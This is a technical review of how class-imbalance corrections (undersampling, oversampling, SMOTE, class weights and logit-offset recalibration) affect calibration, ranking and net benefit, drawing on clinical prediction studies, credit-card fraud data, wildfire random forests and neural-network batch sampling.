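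One side of the dispute holds that imbalance is not a problem in itself. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue that the trouble comes from judging models by accuracy and using a threshold of 0.5, both of which a developer can avoid without changing the training data. They tested this on logistic regression, using patient data and simulations.

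### Ovarian tumours

The patients were 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. The tumour was malignant in 658 of them, or 20%. The models used only the woman's age, the tumour's largest diameter and the number of papillary structures (small projections) in it. The training set had 2,695 women, 518 of them with cancer, and the test set had the other 674. The researchers balanced the training set by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, or left it alone, and fitted two models to each version: ordinary logistic regression and ridge regression, which shrinks the slopes to limit overfitting.

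The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. The calibration intercept was 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression on the original data and 0.05 for ridge, but between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing. With 19.2% of the training set positive, the offset formula predicts

$$\log\frac{0.192}{0.808} \approx -1.44.$$

The 95% confidence intervals at both ends of the observed range include this value. The balanced models therefore overstated the odds of cancer about fourfold, roughly as expected in theory. With that overstatement, a woman whose true risk is 10% gets a score of about 32%.

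The slope changed less, falling from 0.99 for ordinary logistic regression on the original data to 0.85 after undersampling. Undersampling left 1,036 of the 2,695 women, and a smaller sample can cause such a drop, whereas the offset cannot. With ridge regression, the slope after undersampling was 0.93.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model trained on the original data caught only 31% of cancers, with a specificity (the share of benign tumours that raise no alarm) of 96%. The balanced models caught 69% to 75% at that threshold, with specificities of 74% to 78%. The models trained on the original data gave results in the same range when their threshold was lowered to 0.192, the true risk that corresponds to a balanced score of 0.5.

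### Net benefit

Sensitivity and specificity do not show which of these thresholds is better for patients. For that, the authors used net benefit, which weighs the cancers found against the unnecessary treatments. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least $t$, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{N} - \frac{\text{FP}}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms among $N$ patients. The last factor is the exchange rate that the threshold implies, which is 1/9 at a threshold of 10% and 1 at 50%.

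A decision curve plots net benefit against $t$, usually alongside two simple policies. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody has a positive net benefit at low thresholds, where a missed cancer counts for far more than an unnecessary treatment, and a negative one at high thresholds. A model is useful at a given threshold only if it has a higher net benefit than both policies.

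On the ovarian data, the balanced models had much lower curves than the original ones. Their net benefit was negative at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so treating nobody would have been better than following the model at those thresholds. The test set had 140 malignant and 534 benign tumours, so the published rates give rough counts at $t = 0.5$. A balanced model with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 76%, the middle of the reported ranges, finds 101 cancers and raises 128 false alarms. Its net benefit is (101 − 128)/674, or −0.04. The original model finds only 43 cancers but raises about 21 false alarms, so its net benefit is +0.03.

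Rearranging the formula shows that net benefit is positive exactly when precision is greater than $t$. A doctor who chooses a threshold of 0.3 wants at least three in ten of the treated women to have cancer. But a balanced score of 0.3 corresponds to a true risk of only about 9%, so the model also selects many low-risk women, and fewer than three in ten of all the women it selects have cancer.

The balanced models rank the women about as well as the original models do, so the loss comes from reading their scores as probabilities. A doctor who knew the offset could recover most of the loss by raising the threshold. For a true risk of 50%, the right threshold on the balanced scale is about 0.81.

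### Simulations with known risks

One dataset with 140 cancers in its test set cannot rule out a small gain in ranking. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios, combining training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3, 6, 12 or 24 predictors, and event fractions of 30%, 10% or 1%. They generated 2,000 training sets for each scenario and tested every model on 100,000 new patients. The true model had an AUROC of about 0.75 in every scenario.

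Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when events were rare, training sets were small and there were many predictors. In the hardest scenario, a training set of 2,500 patients has 25 events on average, so undersampling leaves about 50 patients for estimating 24 slopes.

The intercepts again followed the formula:

| Event fraction | Offset predicts | Median intercepts after balancing | Without balancing |
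|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower | −0.05 to 0.03 |

Recalibrating the balanced models with a single constant, fitted on the original, unbalanced training data, brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The one exception was ordinary logistic regression in the scenario with about 50 patients left and 24 predictors, where the classes were often perfectly separable and the fit did not converge.

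Adding a constant cannot correct the calibration slope, however. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, pushed the median slope below 1 for both ordinary and ridge logistic regression. Undersampling also pushed it below 1 for ordinary logistic regression. With ridge, undersampling gave a good median slope, but the slope varied widely from run to run.

These simulations favour the natural mix in one respect. The outcomes came from a logistic model, so logistic regression was well specified, and it was already known from theory that balancing cannot improve the ranking of a well-specified model in large samples. The simulations show how large the loss is at sample sizes common in medicine.

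### The case for resampling

The usual argument for resampling, that it raises sensitivity, has force only if nobody can change the decision threshold. In the simulations, models trained without balancing at an event fraction of 1% had a median sensitivity of 0% at a threshold of 0.5, which would make them useless in a clinic whose software has that threshold built in. Balancing made sensitivity and specificity more even, but so did moving the threshold to the event fraction, which discards no data and leaves the probabilities correct.

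Wallace and Dahabreh argued in *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data* (2014) that models trained on imbalanced data give poor probabilities for the rare class in particular. They computed the Brier score separately for each class and found that undersampling improved it among positives. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reject the conclusion, because a lower Brier score among positives means only that the model gave them probabilities closer to 1.

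Their objection seems right. Among positives, the class-specific Brier score is the average of $(1-s)^2$, where $s$ is the model's score. A useless model that gives every patient the same score gets 0.998 if that score is 0.001, 0.25 if it is 0.5, and a perfect 0 if it is 1. When events are rare, a calibrated model should give many positives low scores, because many of them looked like ordinary cases beforehand. In the two-Gaussian example, the perfect natural-rate detector correctly gave 789 of 1,000 positives a score below 0.5.

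Some studies do report that resampling improves ranking. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and van den Bekerom (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, predicted unplanned readmissions within 30 days among urology patients. They compared uncorrected data with six resampled versions, and resampling significantly raised both AUROC and precision for most algorithms. AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, and precision from 0.35 to 0.86. The resampled models overestimated risk, but the authors argue that good ranking can be useful when doctors only need to separate patients at very low risk from those at very high risk.

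Gains that large are a reason to check whether the researchers split the data before oversampling. If they oversampled first, copies of the same patient, or synthetic patients based on that patient, can end up in both the training and the test set. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, a study of models that use measurements from medical images, found that this mistake inflated AUROC by up to 0.34, and by more in more imbalanced datasets. Undersampling caused no significant inflation, because it creates no copies. The Brier score in the urology study also fell even though the models overestimated risk, and uncorrected overestimation normally raises it. Readers of such results should confirm that the test set contained only real patients, included none from training and had the natural base rate.

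### Beyond logistic regression

More flexible models might gain more from balancing, since they have more freedom to learn something different. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) tested six algorithms in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*. Four were standard algorithms: logistic regression, a support vector machine (which looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes), a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). The other two, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample internally. They built 30 models by combining each algorithm with each of five options: no correction, undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by a cleaning step that removes cases whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

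The 18 simulated scenarios combined event fractions of 50%, 20% or 2% with 8 or 16 predictors and sample sizes of half, exactly or twice the recommended minimum. Each scenario had 2,000 simulated training sets. Predictors were normally distributed, but with less variance among positives than among negatives. The true log-odds are therefore a curved function of the predictors, and a plain logistic regression is slightly misspecified. This makes the simulation a fairer test of balancing than one in which the logistic model is exactly right.

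In the scenario with a 2% event fraction, 8 predictors and 1,797 training patients, about 36 of them with the event, the medians for the standard algorithms were as follows:

| Algorithm | Measure | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | slope | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
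| | slope | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | slope | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| | slope | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Balancing changed what the flexible models learned. The support vector machine and the random forest became better at ranking by risk, and XGBoost became worse. The support vector machine's rise from 0.71 to 0.84 is large, although Carriero and colleagues describe the gains as slight.

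Even so, that rise only brought it level with uncorrected logistic regression. Undersampling had cut its training set from 1,797 patients to about 72, so the gain is unlikely to have come from extra information. More likely, the algorithm fitted badly at the natural rate and balancing improved the fit. The authors acknowledge that they tuned the support vector machine and XGBoost less thoroughly than the random forest, but doubt that more tuning would change the effects of balancing.

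Only the four standard algorithms without any correction had intercepts centred on zero in this scenario. At an event fraction of 20%, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble had median intercepts of −1.27 and −1.3 even when trained on the original data. Both values are close to −1.39, the offset for balancing the classes, so the two algorithms' internal undersampling shifts the scores much as explicit undersampling would.

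The authors also recalibrated every model and concluded that recalibration could not always repair the damage. But they fitted only a constant, which left the calibration slopes unchanged, and they fitted it on the validation data, which guaranteed intercepts of zero. For XGBoost after oversampling, which had a slope of 0.25, fitting a slope as well would correct much of the miscalibration, but it would not restore the AUROC, which had fallen from 0.82 to 0.76. With the constant added, all the models had similar Brier scores, and balancing gave better calibration than not balancing in only a few cases, all involving random forests or undersampled support vector machines.

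The comparison was then repeated on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The models predicted death within 90 days of admission from 13 measurements. They were trained on 976 patients, with 166 deaths, and tested on 33,122. All the models with a correction overestimated risk. Every resampling method lowered the AUROC of every algorithm except the support vector machine, whose AUROC rose slightly. The best AUROC came from a random forest trained on the original data. Random forests had stayed well calibrated after oversampling in the simulation at 20%, but they did not on these patients.

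In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction and their consequences* (2024), Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues instead tested analytic correction on logistic regression and tree-based models trained on artificially balanced data. They used two simulated populations and patients from the International Stroke Trial. The balanced models were very poorly calibrated before the correction, which generally improved calibration and left the AUROC unchanged. They conclude that balancing is hard to justify when the aim is a calibrated probability, because it can waste data without generally improving the ranking.

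### Ten clinical datasets

*Tipping the Balance* extends the comparison to ten clinical datasets with over 600,000 patients and base rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. The developers of several published models were invited to retrain them on balanced data and change nothing else. The algorithms ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. Each model had one version trained on the original data and three on data balanced to 1:1.

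The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE, and the figure for undersampling was not statistically significant. Median Brier scores rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. The intercepts are more informative, because one can compare them with the offset for each base rate:

| Dataset and model | Base rate | Offset predicts | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
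|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | 0.20 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

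For logistic regression, all three methods produce almost exactly the predicted offset. Undersampling comes close for the other models too. But for some flexible models, including AutoGluon, which builds and combines several models automatically, oversampling and SMOTE shift the scores much less than the formula predicts. This is probably because such models can fit the repeated or synthetic positives individually. They would then give high scores to those points and others close to them, but leave most new patients' scores lower than the formula predicts.

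Analytic correction can overcorrect a model trained with oversampling. For the oversampled model of 48-hour mortality, subtracting the full offset would change the intercept from −0.91 to about +2.1. The model overstated the odds of death by a factor of 2.5, and after the correction it would understate them by a factor of 8. Learned recalibration is safer after oversampling because it measures the actual shift. *Tipping the Balance* did not test any recalibration, and it notes that ratios milder than 1:1 might do less harm.

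Undersampling noticeably improved the AUROC of one model, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care (base rate 1.85%, 3.7 million measurements), from 0.88 to 0.91. Its calibration slope also rose, from a very poor 0.11 to 0.56. However, its PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The forest ranked patients better overall but did worse at the top of the ranking. A hospital that can respond to only a few alarms a day might therefore prefer the original model despite its lower AUROC.

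Even without resampling, the model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30, close to what balancing would produce at a base rate of about 3%. Its pipeline may already have weighted the classes, in which case the comparison lacked an unbalanced baseline. Undersampling and SMOTE still lowered the model's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.65 and 0.62, respectively.

### Class weights on chest X-rays

Results from tabular models with a few dozen predictors may not apply well to neural networks that learn features from images. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) studied a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 112,120 images, fewer than 2% of them positive. They trained networks with positive-to-negative weights of 1:1, 9:1 and 99:1. An earlier version of the detector had used a ratio of about 99:1.

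Only the equally weighted networks were calibrated. The others overstated the risk, and the error grew with the weight. The analytic correction, which subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds at 99:1, brought the scores close to the line of perfect calibration for all three weightings. Class weights therefore appear to shift a deep network's scores by almost exactly the logit offset.

Caplin and colleagues derive the correction by assuming that the network is loss-calibrated, which means that changing any score to another, for every image that has it, would not lower the weighted loss. They do not assume that the network has found the true probabilities, and a network can be loss-calibrated even if it has learned little about pneumonia. The correction then turns its scores into calibrated probabilities, but cannot add information that the network failed to learn.

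The study's design also made success more likely. It used 400 trained networks for each weighting and averaged 80 of them for every image. Averaging reduces the overconfidence common in single networks, according to the paper. A hospital that runs one network might therefore need to fit a slope as well.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the weights also change what the network learns. If missing pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, one could train with 99:1 weights, or train without weights and adjust the predictions afterwards. The researchers compared the two methods by the 99:1 weighted loss on test images, the quantity that weighted training is meant to minimise. Unweighted training with later adjustment had the lower loss at every stage of training and in all five runs. They found a similar result with transformers, a different type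 of neural network, on a standard set of everyday images.

They explain this by separating two tasks, learning how likely pneumonia is and choosing which score to report. Heavy weights reward the right choice of score but inflate all the predictions. Once predictions are inflated, learning to tell moderately risky images from very risky ones reduces the network's loss by less.

The offset cannot explain the gap, because both methods end up on the same scale. But weighted log loss depends on both calibration and ranking, so the gap could partly reflect scores that are too extreme, which learned recalibration might fix. Showing that weighting harmed the ranking would require comparing AUROCs or, better, detections at a fixed FPR.

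### Moving a model to another clinic

When a model trained at one hospital's natural rate is used at a hospital with a different rate, its logits are offset even without resampling. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) studied this on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They set aside part of each dataset to represent a new clinic and removed images from it to make the most common class up to ten times as frequent as the rarest, while the test set used in development was balanced.

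Calibration error grew as the base rates moved apart. Temperature scaling, a popular way to recalibrate neural networks, did not solve the problem, because it divides all the log-odds by one number and cannot add a constant. Adding a constant for each class kept the calibration error close to zero up to a ratio of 10:1. The constants were fitted on the development data, with each class weighted by its expected frequency in the new clinic divided by its frequency in development. This method needs an estimate of the new base rates but no labelled images from the new clinic, and it still worked when the estimates were slightly wrong.

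Choosing the most probable class produced 25% fewer errors on average with recalibration than without it. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the new base rates. Measures that depend on the base rate were also poor guides to later performance, and F1 changed by up to 0.46 between development and use in models without recalibration. AUROC remained reliable. Among 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one was found to mention recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions.

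A shift of 10:1 is small for rare events. The method also assumes that images of a given disease look the same in both clinics. That was true in these experiments because both sets of images came from the same data, but in practice a new clinic may have different scanners, younger patients or milder disease. The authors therefore still recommend validating on data from the new clinic.

In the simulations of logistic regression and machine-learning models, the researcher knows the true risks and can change the training mix while everything else stays fixed. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the mix or from chance, and with 2,000 repetitions the effect of chance is small. But each simulation draws its training and test patients from the same population, with no missing measurements or disputed diagnoses. Real datasets remove only some of these simplifications. The Boston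 study excluded patients with missing values and split the rest at random, so its test patients came from the same hospital as its training patients.

The ovarian study included only women who had surgery, because the diagnosis required tissue. A clinic would use such a model earlier, to decide who needs surgery, and would also see women with tumours that look harmless. The clinic's base rate would probably be below 20%, and its benign cases would look different from those in the study. The net benefit calculation also assumes that doctors treat every woman above the threshold and no one below it. To learn how many operations a miscalibrated model causes, researchers would have to observe how doctors use its scores.

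## Tests on fraud records and other rare-event data

Most of the clinical datasets had base rates above 2%. Card fraud is at least ten times rarer, so balancing shifts the scores further and discards a larger share of the data.

### The public card-fraud file

Much of the research on card fraud relies on the file that Musayev used, which Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) published as *creditcard*. It contains online payments by European cardholders over two days in September 2013, and came out of a research project with the payment company Worldline. For each payment, it gives the amount, the time since the first payment and 28 anonymous numbers. The researchers computed these numbers by principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with uncorrelated mixtures of them, and withheld the originals for confidentiality.

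The file's base rate of 0.172% seems realistic, since it is close to the rate of about 0.2% in the 75 million payments that Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) later studied in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Balancing the file gives a logit offset of 6.4, and balancing the larger stream would give about the same offset.

Comparisons between detectors are less reliable because the file has only 492 frauds. Ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, leaves about 49 frauds in each test set. A measured TPR of 80% then has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between balancing methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo (2015) compared balancing methods on card-fraud records in two ways, by full cross-validation and by a shorter procedure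 that drops poor methods early. For random forests, SMOTE scored best in the full search, with a G-mean of 0.924, and undersampling scored best in the shorter one, with 0.927. For support vector machines, undersampling was best in the full search and SMOTE in the shorter one. The differences were smaller than the standard deviations, so these results do not show which method is better.

A G-mean of 0.927 also doesn't indicate how many false alarms to expect. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4.5% has that G-mean, and so does one with a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 0.1%. At the file's base rate, the first would have a precision of 3% and the second 60%. AUROC can be similarly misleading. Among the baseline models listed with the file, naive Bayes has the highest AUROC, 0.96, but misclassifies about 2% of payments, or about 5,700. A decision tree with an AUROC of only 0.85 has an error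 rate that rounds to zero.

The anonymous features also make a possible flaw in the usual random split harder to detect. Thieves often use a stolen card several times, and a random split can put some of those payments in the training set and others in the test set. A flexible model might then recognise the card rather than the fraud. In practice, the bank blocks a card after the first fraud it detects, so the later payments would never happen. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues removed the card identifier from their models' inputs for this reason. The public file has no card identifiers, so its users cannot keep each card's payments on one side of the split. They also cannot check whether the offset is the same across merchant types or countries. The file covers only two days, so it provides no evidence on how long a detector or its calibration would last.

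### Calibration before and after the correction

In *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues tested analytic correction on 17 public datasets of real data, with between 2% and 19% positives. They used three algorithms: random forests, support vector machines and LogitBoost, which adds simple models one at a time to reduce the log loss. For each test set, they trained one model on all the remaining data and another after discarding some of the negatives. They repeated this for a range of sampling rates, down to the rate that left equal numbers of positives and negatives. Dal Pozzolo's thesis reports the results in more detail.

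This gave three sets of scores: from all the data, from the undersampled data, and from the undersampled data after correction. He ranked them from 1 to 3 on each dataset at each sampling rate, then added up the ranks. A lower total means better probabilities for the Brier score, while a higher total means better ordering of cases for AUROC. The correction cannot change AUROC.

| Algorithm | Brier: all data | Brier: undersampled | Brier: corrected | AUROC: all data | AUROC: undersampled |
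|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | 19,810 | 29,449 | 20,402 | 22,516 | 23,572 |
| Random forest | 18,336 | 28,747 | 22,577 | 24,422 | 22,619 |
| Support vector machine | 17,139 | 23,161 | 19,100 | 19,595 | 19,903 |

With the correction, LogitBoost did almost as well as when it was trained on all the data. Random forests were still furthest behind, although the gap was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Rank totals count how often one method beats another, not by how much, so they cannot show whether the remaining miscalibration was large enough to matter.

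None of the differences in AUROC was significant, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.87. The thesis reports a strongly significant difference in G-mean, but this is inconsistent with its own p-values, which were all 0.77 or higher. On these datasets, undersampling made the probability estimates worse, the correction undid much of the damage, and there was no clear effect on ranking.

The results were more favourable on the card-fraud file, where undersampling raised the median AUROC and stronger undersampling raised it further. Correcting the probabilities generally lowered the Brier score, especially after heavy undersampling. Dal Pozzolo concludes that undersampling can improve detection when the imbalance is extreme, provided the developer corrects the probabilities afterwards.

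He also converted the threshold so that the corrected scores flag the same payments as a threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scores. On the card file, the converted threshold is a fraud risk of only 0.172%, which would flag more payments than most banks could investigate.

### When discarding negatives improves the ranking

The AUROC gain on the card file is consistent with the theory that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed in their other 2015 paper. Under that theory, undersampling improves the ranking wherever it widens the differences between cases by more than it increases the detector's errors.

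They tested this on two artificial tasks in which they knew the true risk of every case. For each task, they drew 1,000 training sets of 1,000 cases and measured how much the estimated probabilities varied. They then compared the estimated order with the true one, separately for the test cases that met their condition and for those that did not:

| Positives | Negatives kept | Cases meeting the condition | Rank correlation where met | Rank correlation elsewhere |
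|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 89% | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.78 |
| 5% | 32% | 94% | 0.34 → 0.47 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| 25% | 33% | 66% | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| 25% | 78% | 73% | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.87 → 0.86 |

The ranking improved where the condition held, most of all when the classes were fully balanced (the first and third rows). Elsewhere the ranking changed little and usually became slightly worse.

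The true risks are unknown in real datasets, so the authors used the output of a random forest fitted to the whole dataset. The results again supported the condition, but they show only that undersampling brought the ranking of cases closer to the forest's ranking, which may itself be wrong. The share of cases that met the condition ranged from under 50% in one dataset to over 80% in several others, so the authors see no reason to make full balance the default. They also say the condition is hard to use in practice because it depends on the true risks and on a ratio of variances that is difficult to estimate.

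The formula has a further consequence for fraud. Since undersampling increases the variance, it can improve the order only where it stretches differences, which is at true risks below

$$\frac{\sqrt{\beta}-\beta}{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the share of negatives kept. For the card file balanced to 1:1, $\beta$ is 0.00173 and the limit is about 4%. Above that risk, the theory predicts a worse ranking. But the payments that investigators have time to check mostly have risks well above 4% if the detector is any good. A higher AUROC could therefore come entirely from a better order among payments that nobody would check. The forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care behaved like this, with a higher AUROC after undersampling but a lower PR-AUC. The prediction depends on the assumption that errors have the same typical size at every risk, so a comparison of detections at a low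 FPR would be more convincing than either the theory or the AUROC.

### Random forests and wildfires

Phelps and colleagues examined the correction of random forests more closely, using records of wildfires caused by people in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta, Canada. Each case covered a 10 by 10 kilometre area on one day and had 15 predictors, such as temperature, humidity and the length of roads. Fires occurred in 0.06% of cases in the training years, 1996 to 2011.

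The researchers kept every fire and 1%, 4%, 7% or 10% of the other cases. Fires made up only about 6% of even the smallest sample. Each forest had 500 trees, grown until they classified their own training data perfectly. At each split, the algorithm searched a random subset of the predictors, and the researchers tried every subset size from 1 to 15. They applied the analytic correction, then added up the probabilities for 2012 to 2016 to get the expected number of fires.

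If the correction worked, all the forests would predict about the same number, but the highest prediction was more than 40% above the lowest. The predictions rose with both the share of negatives kept and the number of predictors per split. Fire agencies use such predictions to decide where to send crews, so training settings unrelated to fire could affect their plans.

A simulation with known risks and about 2% positives gave a similar pattern. Over 100 runs, the highest average prediction was nearly 20% above the lowest, and almost all the forests predicted too many positives.

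The number of predictors matters because the correction magnifies small differences between high scores. In a larger simulation that kept 3% of negatives, one forest considered two predictors per split and another considered all ten. Their average scores before correction were almost identical, but their highest scores were 0.952 and 0.984, which correspond to odds of about 20 to 1 and 62 to 1. The correction divides both odds by 33, which gives probabilities of 0.37 and 0.65. After correction, the ten-predictor forest's average prediction was 4.9% higher. The correction is exact only for a detector that is calibrated on its own training mix, and at least one of these forests was not.

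Class imbalance in the training set explains the effect of the sampling rate. Phelps and colleagues trained single trees on a million simulated cases at different positive fractions and compared the average prediction with the average true risk on new cases with the same mix. The two agreed at 49.8% positives, but the trees overpredicted by 11% at 16% positives and by 23% at 2%. The trees therefore favoured the rare class, although many researchers believe that learning algorithms neglect it. Keeping more negatives makes the training set more imbalanced, which increases the overprediction, and the correction does not remove it.

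This second explanation is less general. With normally distributed predictors, the overprediction never exceeded about 4%. On the wildfire data, using 11 predictors instead of 15 appeared to reverse the effect of the sampling rate. A different software package also gave substantially different predictions when trees considered few predictors per split. The effect of the number of predictors per split appeared in every configuration. Some of the worst results came from keeping only 0.1% of negatives, which made the training set about 38% positive. Some of those forests predicted more than twice the actual number of fires, for reasons that remain unclear.

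Phelps and colleagues also argue that the formula is wrong for balanced random forests, which draw a new balanced sample for each tree. Because the program draws with replacement, each tree's sample contains only about 63% of the distinct positives, whereas the formula assumes it contains all of them. However, some positives are drawn more than once, so the average number of copies per positive is still one. The formula remains correct if extra copies count as much as distinct positives, but it understates the odds by about 37% if they have no effect. Trees grown until they fit perfectly may fall somewhere in between.

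The beta calibration that they recommend instead includes the analytic correction as a special case, with both coefficients equal to 1 and a constant of $-b$, where $b$ is the logit offset. They did not test it on the wildfire forests, but fitting such a model with a free constant makes the average prediction match the observed rate on the fitting data, which would remove most of the 40% spread on similar data. For the fit, the developer can use the negatives discarded from training but must also set aside some positives.

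*Platt's scaling* fits a logistic regression to the detector's scores, and *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* discusses its limitations in this setting. One problem arises if the scores enter the regression as probabilities. The corrected log-odds must then be a linear function of the probability, but correcting for undersampling means subtracting a constant from the original log-odds, and no linear function of the probability equals that result. Entering the scores as log-odds avoids this problem.

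### Late and selective labels

The researchers in these experiments had a correct label for every case, or treated the labels as correct, but a bank does not have a correct label for every payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how payments are labelled in a fraud-detection system based on their industrial partner's. Fixed rules first block clearly fraudulent payments. The detector scores the rest, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious ones and report their findings within a day. The bank learns of other frauds only when cardholders dispute a payment. After a set period, such as a month, it labels every undisputed payment genuine.

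Some of those "genuine" payments are frauds that nobody noticed. If 60% of frauds are discovered before the bank finalizes the labels, a group of payments with a true risk of 0.2% appears to have a risk of 0.12%, a shift of −0.5 in log-odds. A group with a true risk of 90% appears to have a risk of 54%, a shift of −2.0. The offset is no longer constant, even though every fraud has the same chance of discovery.

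The order of cases can also change, because some cardholders check their statements more often than others. Suppose careful cardholders report 90% of frauds in time and careless ones report 50%. A careful cardholder's payment with a true risk of 0.8% would then have an apparent risk of 0.72%, higher than the 0.5% for a careless cardholder's payment with a true risk of 1%. More data would only make the detector learn this wrong order more precisely.

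The investigators' labels are more recent and more reliable, but they cover only the payments that the detector already flagged. When selection depends only on the score, and therefore on the features, frauds and genuine payments with the same features are equally likely to be selected, so the correct offset is zero. If 40% of the checked payments are fraudulent and the base rate is 0.2%, the formula for label-only sampling instead gives an offset of 5.8, and subtracting it would understate the odds of fraud by a factor of about 330.

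Such data contain almost no ordinary payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to compensate with importance weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of payment that selection makes scarce. This did not improve the detector. They suggest it failed because the weights reduced the influence of the riskiest payments, which matter most for precise alarms. As a check, they instead selected payments at random from those above €500, and the weighting worked. If only the top-scoring payments are checked, those below the cut-off can never be selected, and no weight can make up for their absence.

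Their own solution was to train one detector on the investigators' labels and another on the older, more complete labels, then average the two scores. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The combined detector found more fraudulent cards among those 100 than a single detector trained on all the labels together. The detector trained only on investigators' labels also beat the single detector on this measure, but it had by far the worst AUROC. Its training data had a higher proportion of fraud and contained more genuine payments that looked suspicious, which probably helped it at the top of the ranking and hurt it elsewhere. Its data were also more recent, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

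### Fraud that changes over time

Recent training data clearly helped. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one detector on all the payments from the most recent week, using labels that no bank would have had yet, and it performed better than a detector trained on eight days of older payments. They also simulated sudden change by joining payments from non-consecutive months. After the join, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the detector trained on older labels and by 7.7% for the combined detector.

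Part of the change in precision comes from the base rate. The number of fraudulent cards was lowest in October 2014 and highest in February 2015, and the precision of the alarms fell and rose with it. When investigators check a fixed number of cards, the base rate limits the best possible precision. If 50 cards are fraudulent on a given day and investigators check 100, even a perfect detector has a precision of 50%. A change in precision is therefore poor evidence that the detector has become better or worse.

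When only the base rate changes, a new constant is enough to recalibrate the model, as it was for the models moved to another clinic. If fraud doubles after the training period, for example, the developer must add 0.7 to the log-odds as well as correct for the sampling rates, because that correction only restores the training period's base rate.

Customers also change how they spend, for example during holidays, and fraudsters change their methods, so the features of both classes can shift. Lunghi points out in a thesis on card fraud that traditional detectors do not account for fraudsters adapting to avoid detection. If fraudsters do adapt, the frauds that the detector recognises best become less common, and its ranking of transactions can get worse as well as its calibration.

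Learned recalibration can follow some of these changes, but it needs complete labels, which are weeks old in this system. Investigators could get newer labels by checking payments at random, but at a base rate of 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days, and the most suspicious payments would go unchecked.

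## Experiments on neural networks: how the batches are built

Neural networks are convenient for studying the training mix because they learn from one batch at a time, so a developer can change the mix without adding or removing cases from the dataset. But a large network can memorise its rare cases, which causes effects that matter less for the regressions and trees in the earlier experiments.

### What the network sees in each batch

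In the running example of 100,000 cases with 100 positives, a batch of 256 drawn from a shuffled stream has about a 77% chance ($0.999^{256}$) of containing no positives. One pass through the data takes 391 batches, and only about 88 of them contain a positive.

Suppose half of every batch is positive. Using every negative once takes about 780 batches, which have 99,900 places for positives and only 100 positives to fill them. Each positive therefore appears about 999 times per pass over the negatives. After ten passes, the network has trained on each positive almost 10,000 times, compared with ten times in a shuffled stream.

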